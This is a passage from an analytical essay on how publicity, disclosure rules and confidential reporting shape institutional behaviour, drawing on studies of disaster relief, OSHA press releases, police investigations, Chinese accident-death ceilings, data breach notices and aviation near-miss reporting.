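Besley and Burgess also used newspaper ownership as an instrument for circulation. States where political parties owned more of the newspapers had lower circulation, perhaps because readers trusted those papers less. The results held, but I find this less convincing than the comparison between languages. Parties may buy newspapers where politics is unusually competitive, and competition could increase relief directly. Besley and Burgess found that states responded more strongly to a given shock when political competition was closer or turnout at the previous election had been higher.

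Like the American studies, this study measures what governments distributed, not whether fewer people went hungry. It is still the strongest evidence in this area that scrutiny can make an institution respond better, because the extra food went to states when their harvests had failed. Newspaper circulation also measures a permanent audience, so a minister in a state with many readers could expect coverage of the next drought before it began. The American studies measure the effect of a story that happened to run.

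### Rewards for relief and prevention

If politicians respond to what voters notice, they may neglect work that voters don't see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

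Disaster spending is another case of the multitask problem, with votes in place of a published score. A governor who hands out relief after a flood can be seen doing so on television, but one who prevented a flood by strengthening a levee five years earlier has little to show voters. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, American spending on relief had grown thirteenfold since 1988, while spending on preparedness had stayed flat. More disasters could explain some of the growth in relief, but would also have been a reason to prepare more.

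The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a contrasting view from a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. The two findings can both be true. People may favour preparedness when somebody raises the subject but not think about it when they vote, because a disaster that did not happen was never in the news. If so, legislators could win votes by publicising what they have done to prepare.

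Politics can influence relief without publicity or a phone call like Hunter's. In *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, Farkas and Kim (2025) compared decisions by Federal Emergency Management Agency officials with models of where floods had occurred. The decisions favoured counties politically aligned with the president. If officials anticipate what a politician wants, removing press coverage would not make their decisions neutral.

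### Missing effort and scarce effort

The effect of press attention depends largely on where the additional help comes from. Suppose a news story brings one more crew to a fire, where it saves two homes. If the crew would otherwise have been waiting at its base, those two homes are a net gain. But if it came from an unreported fire where it would have saved five, the result is a net loss of three homes.

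Most of the relief in the Indian and American studies was probably additional, since a state government could release more grain, and an ambassador could declare one more disaster, without necessarily taking anything from other victims. Without press attention, officials would probably have done too little. Attention is therefore valuable here even if it is badly distributed. Television coverage of one storm in India helped its victims without leaving the victims of the unreported storm any worse off.

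Wildfire crews are often scarce. *A historical analysis of factors driving the daily prioritization of wildland fires* (2026) describes how groups of officials from several agencies rank large fires when many burn at once, to decide which should get crews and aircraft first. The United States raised its wildfire preparedness to the highest level on 18 July 2026, and requests for help and equipment still went unanswered, according to LAist. In such a season, a crew sent to please a television audience has almost certainly been taken from somewhere else.

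Diversion of this kind also makes the statistics misleading. If two fires have the same number of crews and coverage moves two crews from one to the other, the covered fire ends up with four more than the other, though the total is unchanged. A researcher comparing the two could conclude that coverage added four crews. Ageikina's result might partly reflect such diversion, so it doesn't establish how much total effort increased.

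Researchers could test for diversion by using the official rankings of fires. They would check whether a fire rises in the ranking when there is little other news, compared with fires that threaten as many homes in similar weather, and whether the fires it overtakes then lose crews. They could also compare quiet fire seasons with busy ones. If coverage mainly supplies missing effort, it should increase the total number of crews at work when some are idle, but if it mainly diverts effort, the harm should appear during the busiest weeks at fires without news coverage.

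## Publicised violations and compulsory notices at other agencies

A news story that draws a crew from one fire to another helps one town but leaves the other with less protection. Publicity about a dangerous factory can help without harming anyone else, if it leads other factories to repair their own hazards. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, has good reason to want this help, because in 2016 it and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they regulate.

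### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In April 2009 an OSHA inspector issued $73,275 in penalties to a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, for hazards that included missing guardrails. OSHA suggested in a press release that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day. A month later OSHA's headquarters standardised the practice by having regional offices publicise any inspection with penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions), roughly the worst 1%. David Michaels, who headed OSHA in 2010, called this "regulation by shaming".

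In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) examined whether a press release about one employer changed the behaviour of others. He studied workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, because their managers were the most likely to see the story. Using OSHA's inspection findings over the next three years, he compared workplaces near an employer whose penalties were just above the cutoff for a press release with those near an employer just below it.

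Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations at workplaces near the cases just above the cutoff. The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24, as in the instrumental-variable studies of news coverage, gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 without one.

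The comparison is more trustworthy than one based on California's damage threshold for power lines would be, because OSHA told only its own staff about the $40,000 cutoff, so employers could not aim for a penalty just below it. Inspectors could have raised penalties to reach the cutoff, but Johnson found no unusual cluster of penalties on either side of it. He also found no effect at a series of made-up cutoffs. Two regions had used the $40,000 rule for years before 2009, and the effect appeared in that earlier period there but not in the other regions. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used the same cutoff to study employees who report their employers. They point out that OSHA introduced no whistleblower rewards or new protections with the policy, so little besides publicity could explain a change.

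OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and accidents and complaints prompt many of its inspections. If a press release led the most dangerous workplaces to prevent accidents, fewer of them would be inspected, and the workplaces that were still inspected would look safer than those in the neighbourhood really were. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. In these, each press release reduced penalties by an estimated 43%, compared with 45% across all inspections, though the 43% estimate is less certain and falls just short of statistical significance.

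The table gives the estimates for wider areas, and for places where unions were weak or strong before the policy began.

| Workplaces in the same sector | Average violations per inspection | Estimated change per press release |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 2.3 | −1.68 |
| Within 10 km | 2.3 | −0.84 |
| Within 25 km | 2.2 | −0.81 |
| Within 50 km | 2.2 | −0.66 |
| Within 10 km, weaker unions | 2.2 | 0.00 |
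| Within 10 km, stronger unions | 2.4 | −1.77 |

The effect shrank with distance, as expected if managers learn of the case from local news. It was also larger where the main newspaper was small, and small newspapers are the most likely to print an OSHA press release. In the 2017 draft of the paper, workplaces in other sectors did not respond at any distance.

The last two rows suggest why employers responded. Where unions are strong, workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby can press their own employer for repairs, and the threat alone may be enough. Johnson found the same contrast between states. There was no improvement in states that let workers in unionised workplaces decline to pay union fees, and a large improvement in states that do not. These places also differ in their industries and politics, so the contrast is weaker evidence than the cutoff itself.

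Managers might instead have learned from the press release which rules OSHA was enforcing. If so, violations of the publicised kind should have fallen more than others. The draft found no sign of this, but in the figures Johnson later published, both kinds fell by 0.22 per inspection near cases above the cutoff, a drop of 25% for the publicised kind and 15% for the rest. The difference is too uncertain to support a conclusion, but managers may have learned something this way.

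The direction of the main result is well supported, but its size is doubtful. A 95% confidence interval for the 1.68 runs from about 0.4 to 2.9, and the upper end is impossible because the average workplace had only 2.3 violations. The same division applied to the most hazardous class of violation implies that one press release would eliminate all of them within 5 kilometres. The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of the range, which would still be a fall of about a fifth at low cost.

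The evidence on injuries is weaker still. In the draft, being near a case above the cutoff reduced inspections prompted by a death or other serious accident by 47%. That effect seems too large, given that crossing the cutoff produced an extra press release only about a quarter of the time. Serious accidents are rare, and when Johnson divided the sample by union strength, none of the estimates for accidents was significant at the 5% level.

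It is also less clear that publicity improved the named employers. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* said that one press release could improve future compliance by the offender and its neighbours as much as 200-plus inspections. But the estimate for offenders is based on only 468 later inspections. Offenders with penalties just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations than those just below it. When Johnson excluded inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference fell to 0.6, which could easily be chance.

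The comparison with inspections also needs care, because it depends heavily on how many workplaces a press release is thought to reach. One press release was equated with "at least 40" inspections in the draft and 210 in the published paper, although the estimated effect on a nearby workplace hardly changed (1.72 fewer violations in the draft). The draft counted only the 20 or so inspected workplaces in a typical neighbourhood and assumed that publicity improved each of them about twice as much as an inspection would.

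The improvement lasted. Inspections in the third year after a penalty showed about the same reduction as those in the first six months. The effect might be smaller today. Both channels that Johnson identified depend on unions and local newspapers, and the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) suggests that their decline could weaken the policy.

### Police investigations after a notorious death

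Fear of bad publicity can lead a factory manager to repair a guardrail, but it may have led police officers in several American cities to do less police work.

The US Justice Department can investigate a whole police department if it suspects a pattern of unlawful conduct, such as excessive force. *Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) studied crime after these investigations and similar ones by states. It separated investigations that followed a "viral" incident of deadly force from those that did not. The viral group included only five cities: Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Ferguson and Riverside.

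Homicides and total crime fell on average after investigations that did not follow a viral incident, but rose after those that did. Devi and Fryer estimate that the investigations that followed viral incidents caused almost 900 additional homicides and almost 34,000 additional felonies. An outside inquiry into police misconduct therefore does not seem to raise crime by itself, and may reduce it. If they are right, the harm came from the combination of an inquiry and intense public anger.

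Their preferred explanation is that officers approached fewer people. In Chicago, encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the announcement, and in Riverside they fell by 54%. This fits the theory of blame avoidance. An officer who drives past a suspicious car may let a crime happen, but nobody will trace it to her, whereas a stop that ends badly could draw public attention to her. The explanation also fits the null result from Washington's body cameras, because officers are less likely to learn what public exposure can be like from routine recording than from a notorious death in their city.

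The most serious objection is that other events around the time of the investigations could have increased killings. In Baltimore, the Justice Department announced its investigation less than three weeks after Freddie Gray died from an injury in police custody. By then there had been riots, looters had emptied pharmacies of drugs, and prosecutors had charged six officers. Cities that had a notorious death but no investigation provide only a rough check, because the government does not choose at random which departments to investigate.

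In Chicago, the effect of the investigation is hard to isolate. Killings there rose from 480 in 2015 to 754 in 2016, so the city accounts for a large part of the estimated total. Stops began to fall around December 2015, when the investigation was announced, but in January an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union and a new state law also began requiring officers to complete a much longer form for every stop. Officers may have made fewer stops to avoid the form, to avoid ending up in court, or both. If the form caused the fall, fewer stops could still have led to more killings, but public scrutiny would have had less to do with the increase.

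The link from fewer stops to more crime is also disputed. Cho, Gonçalves and Weisburst (2023), in *The Impact of Fear on Police Behavior and Public Safety*, found that after an officer died on duty, colleagues made fewer arrests for one or two months, but crime did not increase. Most of the drop was in arrests for minor offences. A modest, temporary retreat therefore seems to do little harm, but a 90% fall in all kinds of contact could still do harm. Evidence from other episodes in which police cut back is mixed.

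With only five cities, it is reasonable to believe that crime rose after these investigations, but hard to be confident about why. The study also does not settle whether policing improved in other ways. Some of the stops that disappeared in Chicago were presumably unjustified, and a full account would weigh that reduction against the increase in killings. Even so, the homicide figures deserve more weight than most outcomes in this field, because a police department can reclassify a theft much more easily than it can conceal a homicide.

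### China's ceilings for accidental deaths

Officials in China had more freedom to adjust the figures. *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (American Economic Association, 2017) explains that the central government began setting annual "death ceilings" in 2004, after accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces had killed large numbers of people. Each province had a ceiling for each of several kinds of accident, and exceeding one could damage an official's chances of promotion.

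Reported deaths then fell. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, tried to find out how much of the fall was real. They divided each reported total by its ceiling and found that many totals were slightly below the ceiling but very few were slightly above it.

An invented example shows why this pattern is evidence that officials manipulated the totals. Suppose that 40 provincial totals would normally fall within 5% below their ceilings and 36 within 5% above. If provinces made their roads and mines safer, the whole distribution would move down. Some totals would fall from 103% of the ceiling to 95%, but others would fall from 110% to 102%, so there would still be many just above the ceiling. If the reports instead show 66 totals just below the ceiling and ten just above, about 26 were probably moved from just above it to just below.

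Real safety measures can hardly produce such a sharp cutoff, because nobody can control accidents that precisely. A province with a ceiling of 1,000 road deaths and 998 by Christmas cannot ensure that only two more occur, but it can record a late December death in January or put it in a category that is well below its ceiling. NHS inspectors used the same reasoning when they looked for missing ambulance arrivals just after eight minutes. OSHA's penalties passed the same kind of test.

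Real efforts to prevent deaths might explain part of the bunching. An official close to the ceiling in November might close dangerous mines for the rest of the year, while one already far over it might not bother. But this would make totals thin out gradually around the ceiling, and it is hard to see how it could produce a sudden drop.

Bunching shows that some officials manipulated their totals, but not how much of the national decline was false. If officials hid a tenth of their province's deaths every year, however close the total was to the ceiling, there would be no bunching, just as there would be none if the province really became safer. To measure the true change, researchers need a count that the officials don't control, such as hospital records or insurance claims.

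The study is also weaker evidence about scrutiny than about targets. The ceilings were public, but provincial officials were mainly concerned with satisfying the superiors who decided on promotions. The English star ratings also put managers' jobs at risk, so we cannot tell from either case how much falsification there would have been with publicity alone.

### Notices of stolen data

In the early 2000s, American states began to pass laws requiring companies that lose customers' personal data to tell the people affected. Schneier gives the economic case for these laws in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. A breach mostly hurts the customers, so a company that can keep it secret has too little reason to prevent it. Having to announce breaches would embarrass companies into spending more on security and let customers protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit.

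*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission in states that had adopted a disclosure law with reports in states that had not yet done so. A 2008 draft, covering 2002 to 2007, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by about 2%, which was not statistically significant. The published version estimated that they reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. Breaches accounted for at most 35% of identity theft with a known cause, and 6.1% of 35% is about 2%, so the two estimates may be closer than they seem.

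A trade newspaper took the draft to mean that the laws don't work. *Please read more carefully*, a blog post, replied that failing to find an effect doesn't show there is none, and that the data might be too poor to reveal one. The complaint is fair, because the commission counts people who report identity theft, and a letter about a breach is likely to make people check their bank statements and report what they find. A law could therefore reduce theft but increase reports of it. National companies may also have notified all their customers once a few states required it. People in states without a law would then have benefited too, and the comparison would understate the laws' effect.

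According to *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, organisations with weak security may be unable to detect a breach. A notification law therefore burdens companies that look for intruders the most, and gives the others a small reason not to start looking. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, adds that researchers have treated the laws as if they were all the same, although some also require notice to regulators or credit agencies and some let a company stay silent if it thinks harm is unlikely. The average effect of such different laws is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

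These estimates will be hard to improve because all the states had adopted a law by about 2022, leaving none for comparison. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws are effective "far from settled". It seems most likely that they reduce identity theft slightly.

Companies can also limit embarrassment while meeting the legal duty. Many state laws allow 30 days or more, so a company can choose when to announce a breach. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, found that listed companies tended to announce breaches on days when they could expect other news to be heavy. Eisensee and Strömberg relied on the timing of floods being unrelated to the Olympics. Companies choose when to announce breaches, so anyone who compares well-covered breaches with poorly covered ones is partly comparing companies that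 were careless about timing with companies that planned it.

### The four-day rule

A short deadline removes most of this freedom. Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required listed companies to disclose a serious cyber incident in a public filing within four business days. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company, but it can omit technical details that would hamper the response.

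The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, not when it discovers the incident. The company makes this decision itself, though it must do so without unreasonable delay. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed in May 2025, within days of receiving a demand for money from someone who had bribed its support contractors for customer data. It estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million and disclosed that in previous months it had caught contractors looking at data without a business reason. Coinbase may well not have understood the significance of these earlier cases at the time, but the example shows how much can happen before the four days begin.

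At first many companies filed under the new rule without having determined that their incident was material, apparently to be safe. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different part of the form, so that investors could tell which incidents were material. As with the California utilities, a change in the number of filings may therefore reflect a change in the rules or in legal advice. Filings also tend to be brief, and lawyers, who often direct breach investigations, have good reason to keep them brief.

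Critics of the rule argue that it helps attackers. A filing can alert an intruder who does not know that the company has noticed him, and he may then destroy evidence or steal what he can before losing access. It can also attract other attackers while the company is still vulnerable. In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the requirement, partly on these grounds and partly because criminals were using the requirement for extortion, they said. In November 2023 a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the rule was not yet in force.

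The extortion complaint has some substance, since a legal duty to disclose gives a criminal one more thing to threaten. But a gang that has sent a ransom note already knows the company is aware of the attack, so a filing does not alert it. Such cases are among the most common to reach investors. The concern about alerting attackers is stronger for spies, who try to stay hidden.

The rule provides for some of those cases by letting a company delay if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. F5, which makes equipment that directs and protects network traffic for many large organisations, learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign government had got into its systems. F5 reported in its filing of 15 October that the hackers had taken source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed, and that the Justice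 Department had approved a delay on 12 September. It released a batch of software fixes on the day it filed. Disclosure on the four-day schedule could have exposed customers to attack before any fixes were available, so the delay was probably right. A company that needs time only to contain its own breach cannot get this exemption.

These individual cases do not establish how often early filing does harm. A better test would compare how long listed and private companies took to remove intruders before and after December 2023, because the rule applied only to listed companies. But companies measure their own containment times, and a company that has just told its shareholders about a breach has a motive to declare it over.

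The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators of critical infrastructure to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rather than to the public. They must report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the agency can use them to warn other possible victims without telling the public or the attacker who has been hit. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. Nobody has to report under the act until a final rule takes effect.

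### Who is exposed, who counts and who can act

The four kinds of exposure differ in ways that go some way towards explaining their results.

| | Who is exposed | Who controls the record | What the audience can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | One employer, as a warning to others | Government inspectors | Workers can demand repairs or leave |
| Police investigations | A department and, after a notorious death, each officer | Police, though killings are hard to hide | Residents can protest, and courts can order reforms |
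| Death ceilings | Provincial officials | Officials in the same province | Superiors can block promotions |
| Breach notices | The company that lost the data | The company | Customers can freeze their credit, and investors can sell |

Whether figures are gamed depends mostly on who controls the record. The clearest falsification is in China, where the officials at risk also supplied the totals. A company that has suffered a breach has similar control, but uses it mainly to decide what counts as material and when to disclose it. Employers could do little to lower OSHA's count of violations except commit fewer of them.

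Publicity seems more likely to lead to improvement when its audience can act on it. OSHA's publicity worked where workers had the bargaining power to use it, and apparently only there. People who receive a breach notice can protect themselves a little, but they can't inspect the company's servers and may have no other supplier, which may be why the notices have such a small effect on identity theft. However, Wisconsin's worst hospitals improved after the public report even though patients did not change hospitals, so managers may respond even when they only imagine that their audience will act.

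Neither condition explains the police results. Homicide counts are about as reliable as any, and angry residents had at least some means of forcing change. The problem in those cities seems to have been that officers could avoid appearing in the next video by making fewer stops. A factory has no similar option, because making fewer repairs won't help it avoid OSHA. Companies that stopped looking for intruders would be doing much the same thing as the officers, and their breaches would go uncounted.

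## Confidential reporting in aviation and the fire service

Outsiders have less to scrutinize when police officers make fewer stops or companies stop looking for intruders. Near misses in aviation are already hard for outsiders to detect, because often only the crew knows that one happened. Regulators use confidential reporting to learn about near misses by protecting the people who report them.

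In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, after its crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines. In April 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to spread such warnings.

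### How NASA's system handles a report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), whether they were involved or only saw what happened. The FAA funds the system, but NASA runs it. Few pilots would willingly confess to the FAA, because it can fine them or suspend their licences. NASA has no such power. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes this arrangement as a buffer between those who report lapses and those who police aviation, and says people in aviation were sceptical of the system at first.

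A pilot who misunderstands an instruction, climbs 600 feet too high and passes close to another aircraft can report it to NASA on a form with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. Analysts first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. Reports of either are not confidential, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name still on them.

For other reports, an analyst may phone her for more detail. Staff then remove her name, her airline and anything else that could identify her. According to the flight-training site Boldmethod, they return the strip to her as proof that she filed and destroy the original report. After that, NASA could not identify her even if a court ordered it to.

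A federal regulation also stops the FAA from using her report to punish her. If the FAA learns about the climb from radar or from the other pilot, it can still formally find that she broke a rule. But under the policy set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will waive the penalty if she reported within ten days (as *Flying* notes), the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't apply if the incident raises doubts about whether she is competent to fly.

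The public can search a database of the anonymised reports, and the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* requires NASA to publish its findings periodically. NASA also sends alerts about particular hazards to the FAA and others who could fix them. By May 2017 the system had received more than 1.3 million reports, according to NASA (2017).

The waiver probably affects which incidents people report. A pilot who thinks radar recorded her mistake has a stronger reason to file within ten days than one who is sure nobody noticed. The database is therefore a good place to look for hazards but a poor guide to how common they are. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the database for a statistically valid sample.

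### Open investigation after a crash

Aviation handles crashes much more openly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, publishes the evidence it collects, its view of the probable cause, and its recommendations. A crash is hard to hide, so investigators don't have to promise secrecy to learn of it.

Federal law restricts two uses of what crash investigators learn. The National Transportation Safety Board may not release cockpit audio, though it publishes a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. Pilots are recorded on every flight, and they would have more reason to object if their last words could be broadcast. The law also prevents anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Bereaved families can still sue and can use the underlying facts, but they have to prove the cause themselves. Without this rule,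 an airline that helped investigators would be contributing to a report that could be used against it in court.

An airline's safety reports are hard to classify, because employees write them in confidence but lawyers want them after a crash. *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment*, a European guide for air traffic regulators, describes two American cases. A judge provisionally protected the airline's confidential reports after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but another judge let the litigants see such material after a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina. Pilots therefore cannot be sure that what they tell their airline will stay private.

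The guide *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* defends a 1996 law that requires the FAA to keep voluntarily provided safety information from the public. It argues that the public loses nothing, because the FAA would not otherwise receive the information. That is true only if people would stop reporting once outsiders could read their reports, and there is some evidence from Denmark that they would.

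### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997 Denmark's aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information act. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. Christensen (2007), who was a director at the regulator, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level.

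Air traffic controllers also feared punishment. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained on national television why they did not report incidents, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. Parliament then voted unanimously to change the law, and the new system began in August 2001.

According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), pilots, controllers and other aviation licence holders must report certain incidents and can be fined if they do not. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is protected from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and disclosing them is an offence.

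Unlike NASA, Danish investigators keep the reporter's name so they can interview her and compare her account with radar and voice recordings. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, keeps reports in a locked compartment that only investigators can open. Investigators tell managers who wrote a report only if it raises concerns about competence, gross negligence or substance abuse. A controller may have to retrain or stop working, though not as a punishment.

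GAIN Working Group E, a group of airlines, unions and regulators, gives the counts for air traffic control. The figure for pilots comes from *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization.

| Danish reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, 1996 and 1998 (contents revealed in 1997) | 100 (index) | about 50 |
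| All air traffic control reports, last year of the old system and first year of the new | 15 | 980 |
| Aircraft closer together than the rules allow, same two years | 15 | 40–50 |
| Pilots' reports of operational incidents, before and after August 2001 | 100 (index) | over 175 |

The rise from 15 to 980 reports, often quoted as the effect of confidentiality, greatly exaggerates that effect. The 15 earlier reports were apparently all about aircraft flying too close together, whereas the new system also covered radio failures, departures from procedure and much else. The fair comparison is the third row, where reports roughly tripled.

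Even that increase had several possible causes. Reporting became compulsory at the same time as it became confidential and controllers were protected from punishment for what they reported. Naviair also briefed its controllers at length, let them report by computer, and set up a department of six investigators who told controllers what had come of their reports.

The fall after 1997 is better evidence about exposure, because the other conditions do not seem to have changed. It is still one episode in one country, with no comparison group. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, cite earlier work that found reporting fell similarly, and sometimes stopped completely, when court proceedings threatened to expose people who had reported in confidence. A Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that reporting was poor in most European states because the people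 who report lack legal protection.

The increase in Denmark lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year in March 2007, so the first year's reports were probably not just a backlog of old grievances or a brief response to publicity.

### More candour or more danger

If Danish aircraft came too close together 60 times a year, 15 reports would mean that controllers reported a quarter of these incidents. At least three things could then explain a rise to 45 reports.

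| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| More candour | 60 | 75% | 45 |
| More danger | 180 | 25% | 45 |
| Some of both | 90 | 50% | 45 |

In Denmark, candour is by far the most likely explanation for the rise in reports, because it is hard to see why controllers would have let three times as many aircraft get too close in the year the law changed. But the European guide goes too far when it treats any rise in reports as a good sign, because a rise after staff cuts or a change of flight routes could easily mean more danger.

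As with China's accident figures, the best way to tell why reports have risen is to compare them with an independent count. Radar recordings can show how often aircraft came too close, and flight recorders can show how often pilots landed too fast. If reports rise while the automatic count stays steady, people are being more candid, but if both rise, flying has probably become more dangerous. A rise confined to minor incidents also suggests candour, since people are more likely to have left those out before than serious incidents that others noticed.

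Falling numbers are just as ambiguous. Danish reports showed that aircraft and vehicles were entering runways without permission, mostly in leisure flying and at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reports of such incidents in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The campaign may have made pilots more willing to report at first, and then more careful. The total number of reports stayed steady, which suggests that people in general were not losing interest in reporting. Private pilots might have been, however, and Christensen gives no independent count of incidents to rule this out.

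### Why firefighters don't report

The American fire service has its own voluntary near-miss reporting system, which collects a written account of each event and basic facts about it. Like ASRS, it also accepts reports about events that other people were involved in. But reporting is sparse. Researchers who use the data assume that most near misses are never reported to the system, and a similar one for ambulance crews received only 11 reports in 2014. SAFENET, which lets wildland firefighters report safety concerns, received 180 reports in fiscal year 2005, the most in its first six years, according to the *2005 SAFENET Review*. Denmark's aviation regulator received about twenty times as many from a country with just over 6,000 licensed aviation staff, though reporting there was compulsory.

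Part of the reason may be that these systems can offer less to the people who report. The FAA can waive a penalty that a pilot would otherwise have faced. A firefighter is more likely to worry about how her captain or colleagues will react, which a national reporting system cannot control.

The best figures on firefighters' reluctance to report are about injuries, which are harder to conceal than near misses. South Carolina State Fire's *Frequency of Reporting Firefighter Injuries* describes a 2019 survey of 1,640 fire personnel, about 9% of those registered in the state. It found that 24% had been injured on the job at least once without reporting it. They said they had not thought the injury was reportable, or had feared retaliation or lost pay. About a quarter did not trust that injury information would stay confidential. Trust was higher among chiefs and officers (60%) than among firefighters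 and engineers (45%), who have more to lose if the information leaks.

Many people also did not know the rules, and confidentiality would not help someone who doesn't know there is anything to report. In a second set of 208 interviews, 82% saw some benefit in reporting injuries and 48% saw a drawback, but nobody knew that the deadline for a workers' compensation report was 90 days.

South Carolina State Fire had planned a third study, in which at least one department would have reported injuries to a private data collector after every shift. The study would have tested whether firefighters tell an outsider more than they tell their supervisors, but the pandemic stopped it.

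Other workers are reluctant too. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a review of 20 studies, found that between 20% and 91% of injured or sick workers had not told their managers or a compensation programme. South Carolina's 24% is not directly comparable, because it is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who had never been injured. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites research in which workers failed to report 81% of injuries at organisations with a poor safety climate and 47% at those with a good one.

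The evidence from hospitals is less clear. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed operating-room nurses in China. Those who had formally reported a near miss rated their workplace higher on safety, but the association disappeared or reversed when the researchers adjusted for similar measures, such as how freely nurses felt able to speak up. The researchers concluded that these measures overlap too much to separate. The survey does not establish which change would lead to more reports, and it did not compare reporting with and without confidentiality.

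### The case against confidentiality

The people at risk in a near miss usually do not find out about it. A passenger whose plane nearly hit another has no right to be notified, unlike a customer whose data a company has lost. In Denmark she could not get the report even if she asked for it, and the public will likewise be unable to get the reports that AI developers make to California. This may be tolerable in aviation, because the passenger in a near miss was unharmed and a crash would bring a public investigation. In a hospital, the incident may have injured a patient who does not know that anyone made a mistake. Secrecy harms her much more, so the success of confidential reporting in aviation is not enough to justify it in medicine.

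Another concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A regulator that relies on voluntary reports needs the industry's goodwill, and it has promised not to punish or publish most of what it learns. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it is being discreet or lenient. Defenders of confidentiality can say that disclosure in Denmark in 1997 halved the information the regulator received, while critics can reply that the industry was able to punish its regulator for obeying the law.

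Keeping the reports at NASA reduces this danger because its analysts neither license airlines nor negotiate with them. NASA (2016) notes that it pays for the system's director itself, to ensure independence and confidentiality. But NASA can't order the FAA to act on a warning.

The most serious objection is that institutions can fail to act on repeated warnings. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and commercial planes had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but did not move the helicopter route.

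Defenders of confidentiality can reply that secrecy was not the main problem. Pilots had reported close encounters with helicopters at that airport, and anyone could read their reports in NASA's online database, with only the identifying details removed. Publishing the pilots' names would have added nothing useful and might have led to fewer reports. The United crew's warning in 1974 supports this defence even more strongly, because it failed when one company kept it to itself, which ASRS exists to prevent.

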